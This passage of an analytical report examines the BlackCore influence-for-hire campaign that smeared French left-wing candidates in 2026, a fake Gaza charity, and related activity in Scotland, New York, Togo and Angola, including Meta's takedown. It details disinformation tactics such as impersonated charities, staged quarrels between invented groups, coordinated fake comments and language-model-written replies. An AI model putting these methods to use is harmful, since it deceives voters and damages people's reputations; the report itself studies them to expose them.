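| "L'Alternative 2026" | 9 February | LFI as a whole | A citizens' voting guide for Muslims |
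| A site with Piquemal's name in its address | 11 February | Piquemal | A new site asking questions few people dared to ask |
| "Delogu for Palestine" | 19 February | Delogu | A letter from Delogu himself |

Viginum has high confidence that the four sites belonged to one system, and thinks a single operator may have created them all. All four used the same WordPress template and Cloudflare, which hides a website's server address, but so do many unrelated websites. The Sophie blog and L'Alternative 2026 also shared a server address and registration date, and both used images generated by Google's AI model Gemini. Nine images across those two sites and "Delogu for Palestine" had the same author name in their metadata, the descriptive details stored inside a file. The Piquemal site has the weakest technical link to the others, though many of the same fake accounts commented on the Facebook pages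 attacking both men.

The operators made careless mistakes. Somebody apparently uploaded a picture of the administrator's computer desktop to the Sophie blog by accident. It showed some of the tools in use and a date written year first, which is unusual in France. The email address and account names on one Facebook page about Delogu misspelled his name as "Delgou". These mistakes are consistent with a foreign team working in a hurry, although a French team could also have misspelled the name.

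### The accusations and the borrowed charity

The operators accused Delogu of rape and accused Piquemal of paedophilia, violence and support for terrorist acts by Hamas. Viginum classifies these claims as plainly inaccurate or misleading.

The case against Delogu relied on "Sophie", who supposedly used a false name because she feared reprisals. Her Facebook page published seven posts between 19 February and 5 March, including a video of a woman with her back to the camera and an altered voice. A genuine witness might well hide her identity in the same way, so viewers could not tell from the disguise whether she was real. The page also showed a supposed conversation with Delogu. A matching account on X replied to three of his posts, where people who already read him could see the accusation.

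"Delogu for Palestine" ridiculed Delogu by displaying a letter in which he supposedly offered to sell a calendar of photographs of himself, some of them nude, to raise money for Gaza.

The campaign also used leaflets in Marseille, which carried a QR code that led to the blog. The Sophie accounts published nine photographs of them, and Viginum worked out where five of the leaflets had been. All four street addresses it gives are in the city's 6th and 7th arrondissements. In *Opération d'ingérence étrangère dans les élections municipales*, a written question to the interior minister in May 2026, Delogu names the same two districts and says the leaflets appeared on official election noticeboards and private cars and were also handed out. His account makes it much less likely that the photographs were faked. It also means the operators had help in Marseille, though whoever put up the leaflets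 may not have known who was behind them.

The operators used a Facebook page called "I am François Piquemal and I am nothing" against Piquemal. On 24 February, they posted "We are not alone" on the page to welcome the new website about him, as if another critic had created it. Viginum concluded that the page and the website were linked.

They also impersonated Enfance et Partage, a French child-protection charity founded in 1977. The real charity's Facebook page dates from 2012 and has more than 10,000 followers. The copy appeared in February 2026 and had 1,900 followers, all with signs of being fake. It worked in stages:

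- From 15 to 22 February it copied the charity's genuine posts word for word, and its profile linked to the charity's real website and telephone number.
- From 22 February it published original posts claiming that powerful political and religious figures escaped punishment for abusing children.
- From 25 to 27 February it published three posts about a supposed criminal investigation into Piquemal, dating from his time as a schoolteacher.

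This was a sensible way to build trust, but the three posts got no reactions, and Viginum found nobody repeating the accusation from them on Facebook or elsewhere. The page had no new posts after 3 March.

Guiraud got less attention. One Facebook page about him was created in 2022 and later renamed, and another appeared on 13 February with spelling mistakes in its title. Both pages attacked his pro-Palestinian positions but did not accuse him of a crime. They shared profile pictures and drew reactions from the same network of fake accounts as the other pages. An email address on one of them suggested that there was a website like the Piquemal one, but Viginum could not find it.

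### A quarrel with the same people on both sides

The website L'Alternative 2026 was the most elaborate part of the campaign. It claimed to help Muslim voters find the candidate in each town who would best represent them, and it called for a religious legal system and fewer restrictions on wearing religious symbols. It displayed these demands beside a map of 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI or backed by it. A reader would naturally suspect that the party had an informal agreement with people who wanted religious law.

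The operators then invented supporters and opponents for the site. For supporters, they used the name of Forsane Alizza, a real but now dissolved Islamist group of about fifteen people, active from 2010 to 2012. The new "Forsane Alizza" had several Facebook pages and a website consisting of one image. One of its Facebook accounts had previously belonged to an avatar called Manon Berger.

To oppose the Islamists, the operators invented Renaissance Catholique Nationale, a Catholic nationalist movement with a name close to that of Renaissance Catholique, a genuine conservative group founded in 1988. On 24 February, its TikTok account warned viewers about a new website that claimed to guide voters. On 2 March, a "Forsane Alizza" page shared the website approvingly. Someone alarmed by the nationalists' warning could find the Islamist page and take it as proof that the threat was real. Viginum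 thinks the operators hoped the exchange would make both sides more visible and deepen divisions over the place of Muslims in France.

Many of these accounts and websites existed before the municipal campaign. The TikTok account dated from September 2024, the nationalist website from March 2025 and the Islamist one from September 2025. The threatening WhatsApp messages sent to National Rally politicians in October 2025 already used the Forsane Alizza name. The operators therefore seem to have prepared the quarrel before the campaign, and in February they added a website that drew LFI into it.

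A TikTok video from 9 February also shows the nationalists on the street in Paris, one man with the movement's flag outside the Sorbonne and another with its leaflet elsewhere in the city. The leaflet resembled the ones in Marseille and had its own QR code, which connects the staged quarrel to the attack on Delogu.

### How the operators faked support

Viginum counted 338 comments from 138 accounts on the Facebook pages "Le Blog de Sophie", "Qui est Sébastien Delogu ?" and "I am François Piquemal and I am nothing". Forty-eight of those accounts commented on at least two of the pages, and three commented on all of them. It would be odd for so many people to independently find obscure new pages about politicians in two different cities. Even more oddly, nine of the 18 visible comments on one video about Delogu arrived at exactly 12:40 on 21 February, five days after the video went up. Most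 of the commenters had profiles of men living in the United States.

At least 39 other accounts posted the material in Facebook groups to reach real users. They had joined many of these groups the previous September. Most of the groups had a national audience, but on 23 February some of the accounts joined one for Arabs in Toulouse and another for Muslims in Marseille. This is good evidence that the operators wanted to reach local voters, and it suggests they were seeking Muslim readers as well as people hostile to Islam.

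The operators also tried to reach Piquemal's own followers. Between 00:01 and 00:02 on 6 March, at least 21 fake accounts commented on a post on his official Facebook page with the same link to the website attacking him. The operators had tried this tactic in October 2025, when accounts spread links to the Forsane Alizza site under a National Rally deputy's post. The tactic takes little effort and puts the link before people who already follow the target, but a candidate's supporters are also the people least likely to believe the linked site.

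"Sophie's" X account lost nearly all its followers within three days. Of the original 416, 403 were accounts created on the same day, and 401 of those had no followers of their own. Nine of the remaining 13 belonged to a network of fake accounts that otherwise promoted ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, and its French campaign. At most four of the 416 could therefore have been real people.

The operators paid a press-release service to place an article promoting the site L'Alternative 2026 on legitimate websites, including that of the Associated Press. Viginum thinks they wanted L'Alternative 2026 to rank higher in search results. Anyone who looked it up might also have taken the Associated Press web address as a sign that journalists had checked the story. Viginum found only five shares of the site on social media, two of them by the invented Islamists and the invented nationalists.

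### How Viginum applied the four-part test

Rokh Solis met all four conditions for foreign digital interference, but not equally easily.

The content had to be plainly inaccurate or misleading. The accusations of crimes, the borrowed charity and the two invented movements clearly qualify. The pages about Guiraud are less clear, since criticising a politician's views on Gaza is ordinary politics. They were misleading because a network of fake accounts made the criticism look popular. Viginum judged the campaign as a whole, so not every page had to meet the requirement on its own.

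The spread had to be artificial or automated, massive and deliberate. Comments arriving in the same minute and followers created on the same day are good evidence that it was artificial and deliberate. It is harder to show that it was massive, because a few hundred comments are not many by Facebook's standards and Viginum itself says that very few people saw the material. But intended spread also counts, as Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, confirmed to Pédech. Given the number of platforms, the repeated attempts at amplification and the paid press release, it is reasonable to think the operators wanted a much bigger audience than they got.

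Viginum concluded that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved, which is enough to meet the test. It relied on Hebrew characters in image files, an Israeli location for the nationalist TikTok account, and the overlap with accounts promoting ELNET.

Finally, the campaign had to be liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests. Viginum reasoned that the operators had deliberately tried to distort what citizens knew before a vote, and that such an attempt is harmful by nature. Dhiver later said that none of the interference operations around the elections was likely to have distorted what citizens knew. The two statements are compatible because the legal category concerns what an operation could do or tries to do, while Dhiver was judging what had happened.

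The test therefore cannot measure success, because an operation can meet all four conditions without changing any votes. A campaign can also fail the test if it is open and honest about its origin, even if it changes thousands of votes.

### How many people saw it

Viginum describes the campaign's visibility as very low. Dhiver similarly told Pédech that none of the four interference operations Viginum found around the municipal elections spread beyond its own network of accounts and sites. One of the others, Hydras Danbau, used more than 100 Facebook pages and 73 websites, far more than Rokh Solis. Two pro-Russian operations copied a Paris candidate's campaign website and faked news reports from well-known outlets.

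This is mostly right for Rokh Solis, but slightly too strong. Sud Radio, a French radio station, published a post on X about L'Alternative 2026, and fake accounts posted links to the site and a screenshot of a "Forsane Alizza" post underneath. Viginum does not say whether the station believed the site was genuine. The earlier WhatsApp messages had reached real politicians, and the news site Atlantico reported on them. The nationalist TikTok account had 112,500 followers, but it had published anti-Muslim videos in English for months before turning to French politics, so many of its followers may not have been French, or even real.

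Schumann (2026), in *French municipal elections hit with foreign interference allegations*, reports that Viginum based its early assessment on low engagement figures and acknowledged that the true impact was difficult to measure. Likes, comments and shares are public, but the number of people who read a post in a Facebook group without reacting usually isn't, and nobody can count how many people noticed a leaflet on a wall in Marseille.

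Dhiver partly attributes the low reach to the election protection network, a group of French authorities that includes Viginum. The network shared technical details with the platforms and publicly exposed the operations. This probably helped in March, when most of the central avatars disappeared, but it cannot explain the low reach in the weeks before. The fake charity's posts had received no reactions since mid-February, and the other pages had no visibility before the fake comments appeared. The operators had given the new pages about a month to find an audience, which was probably too little time.

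### What Delogu and Piquemal say it did to them

Delogu describes a kind of harm that an operator can cause without reaching any voters. He says that on 1 March a person claiming to be an independent investigative journalist emailed him and gave him 48 hours to respond publicly to the accusations. The same person then contacted him through WhatsApp on his personal phone. He went to the police the next day and filed a further complaint in May. Viginum's study does not mention this person, so there is no independent evidence connecting the messages to Rokh Solis. But they came while the Sophie accounts were active and repeated the same accusations. Responding publicly would have spread the story, but staying silent risked making him look as though he had something to hide.

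In May, Piquemal questioned the government in parliament about the vote. In *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales*, he asked whether associates of Israel's prime minister now decide some French elections. He also accused the government of shelving Viginum's report, which it had not yet published. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that the interference was not very visible but obviously malicious, and that an election judge would decide whether it had altered the vote. In August, Piquemal published a book about the affair, as Toulouse7 reported in *François Piquemal publie « Élection sous influence »* (2026).

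His strongest evidence may not involve Rokh Solis. During the weekend of the second round, fake advertisements appeared on the second-hand marketplace Vinted, in the mobile game Candy Crush, on betting sites and on the website of the Toulouse newspaper La Dépêche du Midi. They used his slogan and the logos of activist groups, and were made to look like support for LFI but carried racist messages. His campaign manager, Inès Djelida, told Schumann that they seemed to have circulated for about four hours, during the period when campaigning is illegal. She was certain they had affected the result and said thousands of people could have seen them.

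Viginum's study of Rokh Solis does not mention these advertisements, and nobody has publicly shown who bought them. Unlike the rest of the campaign, they could have reached real voters without help from avatars, because advertisers pay to have their ads shown. The advertising companies should know how many times the advertisements appeared and who paid for them.

According to Wikipedia's *2026 Toulouse municipal election*, the sitting mayor, Jean-Luc Moudenc, beat Piquemal in the second round by 92,152 votes to 78,925. With the same turnout, Piquemal would have needed about 6,600 of Moudenc's voters to choose him instead. If only a few thousand people saw the advertisements, they could not have switched that many votes, even by persuading everyone who saw them. If tens of thousands saw them, it would be conceivable but still unlikely.

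A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Piquemal merged his list with that of the Socialist François Briançon between the rounds. The two lists had won 82,519 votes separately, and the merged list won about 3,600 fewer, even though turnout rose by six percentage points. A smear could have contributed to the drop, but it seems simpler to explain it by Socialist voters who did not want an LFI mayor.

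The party did well elsewhere. La France insoumise (2026) reports that its lists gained 9.3 percentage points over 2020 in the first round in cities of more than 100,000 people. The campaign therefore seems unlikely to have seriously damaged the party nationally, but individual candidates might have done even better without it.

On 14 October, the administrative tribunal in Toulouse rejected Piquemal's challenge to the election result. According to his lawyers, whose account appears in *Municipales 2026, François Piquemal saisit le Conseil d’État* (Cérez, 2026), the judges accepted that the interference was real but found no evidence that it had specifically reached people in Toulouse. The lawyers object that this puts the whole burden of proof on the victim. Piquemal has appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

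They have a point about the burden, because the platforms and advertising companies hold the best evidence of who saw what. Still, there is public evidence that the operators tried to reach voters in Toulouse. They joined a group for Arabs in the city and put their link on a Toulouse candidate's official page, where local people were likely to see it. This does not show that many voters saw the material or that it changed their votes.

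### Does low reach mean the campaign failed?

flyingpenguin's *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation* argues that counting likes misses what is for sale. On this view, the valuable product is a capacity to run campaigns that survives exposure, and persuasion is secondary. The fake accounts and websites are disposable. The people and companies making the software can stay in business, because making marketing software is legal. By documenting an operation that got caught and carried on, Viginum would then have written BlackCore's advertising for it.

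Evidence suggests that parts of the operation survived. About half of the 39 accounts that posted in groups, including the fake charity page, were still active when Viginum published its list in June, three months after Le Monde exposed the campaign. One avatar with a French name was given an Israeli name and location in March, and Viginum thinks operators may have been preparing some of the accounts for future use. The course in Angola apparently ran for another seven weeks. Fake accounts that Viginum links to related infrastructure were still commenting under Scottish politicians' posts on 8 May.

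Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026) lists operations in several countries, so the same capacity may have served many clients. But the New York election was in November 2025, four months before anyone exposed the French campaign, so any operation there cannot show that the capacity survived exposure.

No one tried to destroy the whole operation in March either, and Viginum had no power to do so. The survival of some accounts after a newspaper article is better evidence of weak pressure than of good preparation by the operators. The pressure and the damage were both greater in May, when Reuters named BlackCore. The company's website and LinkedIn page disappeared, along with the related sites that had hosted the suspected tools. A company can start again under another name, but it then has to find clients without using the old one.

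Reusing accounts also makes an operation easier to trace. Some of the French avatars had joined groups in New York, liked posts by avatars aimed at Angola or changed identities, and Viginum followed these traces from one operation to the next. Using new accounts for every job avoids this problem, but the operator has to buy them and wait for them to become believable.

Another problem with the objection is that the seller and the client wanted different things. BlackCore may well have kept enough accounts, software and experience to do another job, which would be a partial success for the company. But it advertised reach among real people, and a client who paid to damage three candidates before 15 March got posts with no reactions, followers that vanished within days and a front-page scandal about foreign interference. Parts of the scandal may even have helped the candidates by giving them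 a good reason to tell voters that the accusations were false.

The client may have wanted the scandal. Dhiver told Pédech that the pro-Russian operations aim less to convince people than to get talked about and make it harder to tell truth from falsehood. A client with those aims would consider a story in Le Monde a success. The French evidence does not fit this explanation well, because most of the central avatars disappeared soon after the story came out, and operators who wanted attention would have had little reason to remove them. But the platforms may have removed some of the avatars, so their disappearance is not conclusive.

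The better test is whether the surviving accounts or tools are used in another campaign. France elects a president in 2027, and Dhiver expects the risk of foreign digital interference to rise.

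## Scotland, New York, Togo and a false charity for Gaza

While tracing the French campaign, investigators came across four smaller cases that may involve BlackCore. The evidence is strongest for a false charity for Gaza. That evidence also bears on the cases in Scotland and Togo, because Viginum found both through the charity. The evidence on New York comes from a few accounts that were later used in the French campaign.

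### Sadaqah Palestine

*Sadaqah* is a Muslim term for voluntary charity. "Sadaqah Palestine" described itself in English as a non-political, non-profit organisation helping Palestinian families, children and refugees. Guiton and Benjakob found no trace of it beyond its website and social media accounts, and it was not in the British charity register. The Haaretz version of their inquiry, quoted in *UK election interference* (Glenton, 2026), adds that similar American, European and Israeli records did not list it either.

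Somebody bought the charity's domain on 12 February 2025 and let it expire a year later. The Internet Archive had saved only an empty blog page, but the search engine Bing had kept traces of a fuller page with a form for donating by bank card. According to the Haaretz passages that Glenton quotes, the page carried an appeal for ordinary donors to step in because USAID, the American aid agency, and UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, had halted most of their operations.

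At least three social media accounts promoted the site.

| Platform | History | Activity | Followers and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Created in December 2012, renamed in February 2025 | Posts from February to December 2025 | Replies mostly from supposed American fitness coaches and accounts located in Vietnam |
| Instagram | Created in July 2019, later renamed | Four posts, all dated 21 February 2025 | 230 followers, nearly 70 of them profiles of women with Russian names and typical signs of mass creation |
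| Facebook | No longer exists | Four advertising campaigns in October and November 2025 | About 4,000 followers |

The X account gave its location as Palestine, but X and Instagram both placed the accounts on their platforms in the United Kingdom. The X banner was a news agency's photograph of a woman holding a small girl in Gaza City, and the photograph had appeared in several well-known newspapers. The Instagram posts showed children and Unicef parcels and asked for donations through a link that did not work when the journalists checked it.

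Guiton and Benjakob could not say for certain that the same people ran the donation page and all three accounts, but it seems very likely. The X and Instagram profiles had the same logo and published the same four items within days of each other, and the Facebook ads used the photograph from the X banner.

### The shared mail server

A domain's public settings show which mail server sends and receives its email. Old records of these settings linked the charity to BlackCore. For as long as the charity's domain existed, it used a mail server belonging to one of the two other domains that had shared BlackCore's British server. Viginum found one copy of the avatar generator on that same domain.

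Viginum found only three domains that used this mail server. That makes it stronger evidence of a connection than a server run by a big email provider, which handles huge numbers of unrelated domains. Guiton and Benjakob also traced several of the other domain's subdomains to a machine in Germany. Since February 2025, only one other web address had pointed to that machine, and it belonged to the charity.

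Haaretz also cites evidence from digital certificates, the public records created when a website sets up an encrypted connection. The combined evidence makes it very likely that the same people, or people working closely together, managed the charity's website and the other domain.

It is less certain that those people were BlackCore, because the other domain's main link to BlackCore is still the shared British server. The charity's domain was also about six months older than BlackCore's. If the same operators ran both, they probably started the charity before they adopted the BlackCore name.

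### Whether anyone gave money

Nobody has established whether the charity collected any money. The journalists found the remains of a payment form but no record of a donation, and neither the X account nor the Instagram account answered their questions.

The four Facebook advertising campaigns ran between 27 October and 4 November 2025 and targeted British audiences. The largest lasted six days and reached a little over 2,000 accounts on Meta's services and partner sites. If one in a hundred of those accounts had led to a £20 donation, the total would have been about £400. Donations could have been higher because the site was online for much longer than the advertising ran, but the scheme doesn't look very lucrative.

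Haberler's *Fransa'da İsrailli firmanın "Filistin'e destek" adı altında dolandırıcılık yaptığı iddiası* (2026) presented the affair to Turkish readers as an alleged fraud by an Israeli firm in the name of supporting Palestine. The headline goes further than the findings of Libération and Haaretz. Asking for donations to a charity that apparently does not exist is deceptive, but nobody has identified a donor who lost money, and the evidence of BlackCore's involvement rests on technical links.

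Guiton and Benjakob call the site a "honeypot", which in computer security means a decoy that attracts and traps visitors. They raise three possible purposes and leave the question open:

- taking money from people who wanted to help;
- collecting personal data about people who sympathise with the Palestinians;
- infecting visitors' devices with malicious software.

A card form would suit either of the first two aims, because donors usually enter their names and contact details as well as card numbers. The small advertising campaigns count slightly against money as the main aim, although a failed fraud would look much the same. A list of British sympathisers could be valuable to someone planning another influence operation, but there is no evidence that anyone compiled one. Spreading malicious software is the least supported aim, since neither the journalists nor Viginum report finding any.

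The operators may also have cared less about visitors than about the accounts. A profile with months of pro-Palestinian posts could be useful later as an avatar, and the charity's posts would have been a convenient place to test automated comments. The fake replies fit this idea, but a fraudster would also want them to make the charity look popular. If a payment company handled the card form, its records could show whether anyone paid, but not what else the operators intended.

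### Scotland: 1,400 comments from 256 accounts

Viginum found that some of the accounts replying to the charity's posts on X had also commented on Scottish politics. At least 256 accounts from this network posted about 1,400 comments in English, in a coordinated way, on four occasions between 6 January and 8 May 2026. Scotland elected its parliament on 7 May, the day before that period ended.

Most of the comments appeared under posts by three accounts:

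| Account on X | Comments |
|---|---|
| John Swinney, Scotland's first minister | 652 |
| The Scottish National Party (SNP), which he leads | 338 |
| The first minister's official government account | 112 |

The remaining 300 or so were elsewhere. On average, each fake account posted five or six comments, and each of the four occasions produced about 350. If many of these appeared under the same post, readers could notice them, and they could make a politician look less popular than he is. But Viginum does not report how many real people saw the comments or replied to them.

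Its study also does not describe what the comments said. The SNP told STV News that it had noticed a rise in negative interactions during the campaign (*Israeli tech firm accused of interfering in Scottish election*). Hostile comments from fake accounts could have contributed to this, but any governing party can expect more abuse from real people before an election.

The activity was almost certainly fake. Its link to BlackCore is less certain and depends on the accounts' earlier work for the charity. The accounts mostly promoted posts about lifestyle and cryptocurrency, but Viginum thinks somebody occasionally used them for more specific operations.

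The network looks a lot like a commercial commenting service. If it was one, the people behind the charity and the people targeting Swinney could have been separate customers. BlackCore might have owned the network, rented it or had nothing to do with the Scottish order.

Viginum also makes the connection because the accounts behaved like the ones that commented on the French pages about Delogu, Piquemal and Guiraud, including by posting comments written by a language model. This makes a common operator more plausible, but different sellers of fake comments could easily use similar software and leave similar traces. The evidence supports a suspicion that BlackCore was involved. It is weaker than the evidence on the charity because it depends on the charity as an intermediate link.

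Stargardter reported that Swinney had called the situation in Gaza a "man-made humanitarian catastrophe" and said a genocide might be unfolding. These views might explain why a pro-Israel client would target him, but they are not evidence that such a client existed.

Neither Swinney nor the SNP initially responded to Reuters. The SNP later called the findings "deeply concerning". Swinney used the same words and urged the UK government to take online interference more seriously, according to UK Defence Journal's *Israeli firm suspected of interfering in Scottish elections*.

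### New York: a few accounts in local groups

Viginum's evidence on New York comes from the Facebook accounts that later spread the French material through groups. On 6 and 7 October 2025, two of these accounts shared posts from the page of Andrew Cuomo, a former New York governor who was running for mayor as an independent after losing the Democratic primary to Zohran Mamdani. Mamdani won the election on 4 November.

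A few accounts also joined American groups that month. Viginum's full list shows they joined groups for other parts of the world at the same time.

| Type of group | Place | Date joined |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of Ozone Park | Queens, New York | 8 October 2025 |
| Residents of Morris Park | The Bronx, New York | 8 October 2025 |
| Residents of Woodhaven | Queens, New York | 12 October 2025 |
| #WalkAway, a campaign urging people to leave the Democratic Party | United States | 8 October 2025 |
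| Local politics in Brockton | Apparently Brockton, Massachusetts | October 2025 |
| A community council for three neighbourhoods | Aberdeen, Scotland | 8 October 2025 |
| A discussion group with a Swahili name | Apparently Kenya | 8 October 2025 |

Three of the groups are clearly about New York neighbourhoods, and accounts joined them within a month of the election. Together with the shared posts, this is a reasonable basis for suspecting some interest in the mayoral race. But Viginum counted only four accounts in the Woodhaven group and four in #WalkAway. The largest number, six, joined the group for Brockton, which is in Massachusetts.

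The other groups make the operators' aims harder to determine. An account that joins groups in the Bronx, Aberdeen and Kenya on the same day could be preparing for operations in all three places, or the choice could be as haphazard as that of a keyboard players' group, which accounts from the same set joined in January. The later comments about Swinney make the Aberdeen group notable, but they were posted on X by a different set of accounts.

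Viginum does not report what, if anything, the accounts posted in the New York groups, and it does not describe any attack on Mamdani. Ordinary supporters also share a candidate's posts, and doing so was deceptive here only because the people sharing them were invented. More than two million New Yorkers voted, so two such accounts are very unlikely to have made a difference. Nothing published suggests that Cuomo's campaign knew about them.

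Viginum's public evidence shows that some of the same avatars engaged with New York politics, but it does not show a sizeable campaign. There may have been more activity that outsiders can no longer see, because the investigators were looking back eight months and many of the French accounts had disappeared.

These accounts are strongly connected to the French operation because it used the same ones, but their connection to BlackCore can be no stronger than the French operation's. Brillant did not say who the target in New York was. Neither Mamdani's team nor city or state officials immediately responded to Stargardter.

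### Togo and "Politizando Angola"

The evidence of activity in Togo is the most limited. Viginum used a telephone number on the charity's website to find a TikTok account about Africa, created on 10 April 2025. An outside lookup tool placed the account in Israel. One of the account's posts promoted the opening of an Israeli humanitarian hospital in Togo. Viginum also found a second TikTok account that had nearly identical posts and presented itself as a source of African news. It too had a location in Israel.

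Viginum found a review on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, by a customer who seemed to have ordered the charity's logo. The same customer had reviewed freelancers for making AI-generated videos, apparently for audiences in Togo or Gabon. The customer had also reviewed work on a website for a company in Israel, and that website used the same internet addresses as BlackCore's.

This last overlap is weaker evidence of a link to BlackCore than the shared mail server. Viginum does not say how many other sites used these addresses, so there is no way to judge how unusual the overlap was.

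The telephone number and the logo separately link the charity to content about the same part of Africa, so the charity's operators plausibly had some work connected with Togo. However, Viginum does not identify the finished videos or report how many people watched the TikTok posts. It also cannot tell from the reviews whether the videos were for Togo or Gabon.

Any deception in promoting a hospital would lie in hiding who was promoting it, for instance by presenting an Israeli operator as an African news source. Togo's government did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

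One avatar in the Angolan network may be a further sign of interest in the region. Its operators had changed its name from Ana Dos Santos to Kodjo Mensah, an ordinary name in Togo or Ghana. They might have been preparing it for a new audience, but a single name change could have many explanations.

One of the TikTok account's videos displayed the logo of "Politizando Angola" (roughly, "politicising Angola"). The logo led Viginum to an Instagram account with almost the same name, created in January 2026, and to the inactive Facebook page that had joined the same groups as the Angolan network.

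BlackCore's course in Angola began the same month. Nobody has shown that "Politizando Angola" was part of the course, and a logo in a video does not prove that the same people ran both accounts. Still, a telephone number, a logo and Facebook groups link the charity to the Angolan network, and this evidence does not depend on the mail server. Since BlackCore was apparently working in Angola too, it would be quite a coincidence if the charity's operators shared technical systems with BlackCore and independently took an interest in Angolan politics.

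### "Meddled" or "suspected of meddling"

Some news coverage made these cases sound more certain than they are. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* attributes the claim to France, but Brillant had said only that the methods seen in France "appear" to have been used elsewhere. The Reuters text below the headline was more careful, describing BlackCore as suspected of meddling in the New York and Scottish elections and of operating in Angola and Togo.

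Angola does not hold its next general election until 2027, and Viginum's study does not connect the traces in Togo to any vote. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland*, kept the word "suspected" and left out the two African countries. The headline describes the Scottish case fairly. It also accurately reports what French officials suspected about New York, but readers could easily imagine a much bigger operation there than the one Viginum documented.

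British coverage added the claim that the Scottish comments contained misinformation about Swinney. Paterson (2026), in *Israeli tech firm targeted John Swinney in election misinformation campaign, France says*, attributed this claim to French authorities. The BBC's *Israeli tech firm accused of targeting First Minister in election* similarly described the firm as spreading disinformation.

Viginum's study supports a narrower claim, that fake accounts left coordinated comments. A fake account can post a true statement or a simple insult. But Brillant had called the foreign cases likely examples of foreign digital interference, a category that requires inaccurate or misleading content, so his analysts may have seen false claims in the comments without publishing them.

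Paterson also reported a French claim that the company had tried to smear candidates in New York. The published traces show only two fake supporters sharing Cuomo's own posts in New York, and no smear against any candidate there.

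## Meta's August 2026 takedown and the part played by AI

Meta could see far more of the accounts than outside investigators could. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on 27 August, described an influence-for-hire network from Israel that the company had removed from Facebook and Instagram. The network had used AI to automate much of its artificial amplification.

### The network Meta removed

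Meta took down 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 32,500 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and about 248,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators also used TikTok, X and their own websites. They spent about $100 on advertising, some of which may have paid for the small campaigns for the false Gaza charity. Meta linked the network to individuals in Israel and thinks they probably worked for several clients, but it did not name any person, company or client.

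BlackCore advertised 1,600 avatars on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and Meta found 1,259 accounts on Facebook and Instagram alone. If the network was BlackCore's, 1,600 is plausible as a count of its accounts. But the network included clusters of crude automated accounts that existed only to boost the others, and few buyers would consider those convincing fake people.

Most of the accounts were on Instagram, where outsiders had found very little. Meta's count also seems incomplete. Viginum described at least six Facebook pages that attacked French candidates or posed as a charity, but Meta counted only four pages for the whole network. The operators may have deleted some before Meta acted.

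The network's Instagram following of 248,000 is a poor measure of its organic reach. The network's own accounts could make up only about half a percent of those followers, so nearly all came from elsewhere, but operators can buy followers. Meta does not estimate how many were real.

### How "Mother-Child" worked

The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The "mothers" were presumably the main accounts, which posed as local news sources, religious organisations, civic groups or activists. The "children" were the automated accounts that commented on their posts. The operators hoped that busy discussions would lead the platforms to show the posts to more people.

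AI wrote the comments. In a separate passage on AI, Meta describes a commercial operation in Israel that had connected its software to an AI platform through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Meta describes this operation and the network in such similar wording that they are almost certainly the same. The software presumably sent the model the text of a post and got back comments on its subject, which the child accounts then published.

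Fake accounts that all publish the same text are easy to spot, which has long been a problem for operators. Meta noticed this repetition in a different network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria. Operators can avoid it by using a language model to write a different comment for each account that fits the post.

AI does not help with timing, however. Nine comments appeared under one French video in the same minute, and together they look implausible no matter how natural each one sounds.

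The method also did little for the French pages, which hardly anyone seems to have seen. Fake comments may get more people to see a post, but those people still have to find it interesting.

### Was it BlackCore's network?

The Citizen Lab thinks it probably was. Antipov gives this judgement without explaining it in his summary of Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), the note on the Angolan course. Other investigators' findings provide some good reasons for it.

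The best evidence linking the August network to BlackCore is Meta's statement to Reuters in May, which tied the African operation in BlackCore's documents to the French campaign and to Israel. The network in the August report also came from Israel and targeted France and several African countries, so Meta was probably describing the same network both times.

The targets match earlier findings closely too.

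| Target | What Meta found | What others had found |
|---|---|---|
| France | Brands that criticised candidates before the municipal elections; claims about "Islamization" | The Rokh Solis campaign |
| United Kingdom | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns | Advertisements for the Gaza charity; comments on Scottish politicians |
| Togo and Gabon | Partisan content | TikTok posts about Togo; orders for videos aimed at Togo or Gabon |
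| Angola | Anti-government messages | Accounts that praised the government; the training course |
| United States | A small cluster aimed at New York's mayoral race | Avatars in New York neighbourhood groups |
| Australia | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns | Nothing |
| Iran | Anti-government messages | Nothing |

Viginum could not tell whether the freelance videos were for Togo or Gabon, and Meta's finding suggests that they may have been for both. Meta also adds to the limited evidence on New York, where it found that the accounts posted in local groups and wrote comments.

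Meta describes the network's messages in Angola as anti-government, but the 48 accounts Viginum identified praised the government, and BlackCore's course taught government employees to promote it. BlackCore could have had clients on both sides. Its operators could also have given some avatars opposition views to get them into opposition groups, and one of the 48 accounts did join a group for supporters of an opposition politician. Or Meta may have summarised the material badly, since it covers Iran and Angola in a single phrase. Without examples of the posts, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

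Even so, "probably" seems right, and if anything a little cautious. The main reason not to use a stronger word is that Meta did not name BlackCore. Meta does name companies when it is confident, and in the same report it named the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm behind the Doppelganger campaign. It may have identified people in Israel but been unable to connect them to a firm, which would be understandable, since nobody has found a registered company called BlackCore.

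### What AI did and what people still did

Meta found generative AI in every network it described in the August report, so the use of AI cannot be used to tell whether BlackCore was behind an operation. It is more useful to ask which tasks AI took over, and the evidence for this varies a lot from task to task.

| Task | Who found AI | Strength of the evidence | What AI did not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
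| Faces | Viginum and the Citizen Lab, in Angola | Good, though the Citizen Lab says only "probably" | The accounts that displayed them |
| Illustrations | Viginum, on two French websites | Strong; Viginum identified the model as Google's Gemini | The websites and the false stories |
| Video | Viginum, from reviews on a freelance marketplace | Weak; nobody has identified the finished videos | Freelancers to make them |
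| Comments | Meta and Viginum | Strong; Meta found the automated system | Accounts to post them |
| Finding groups | Viginum, which saw the search tool | Strong that the tool existed, weak that anyone used it | Getting avatars into the groups |

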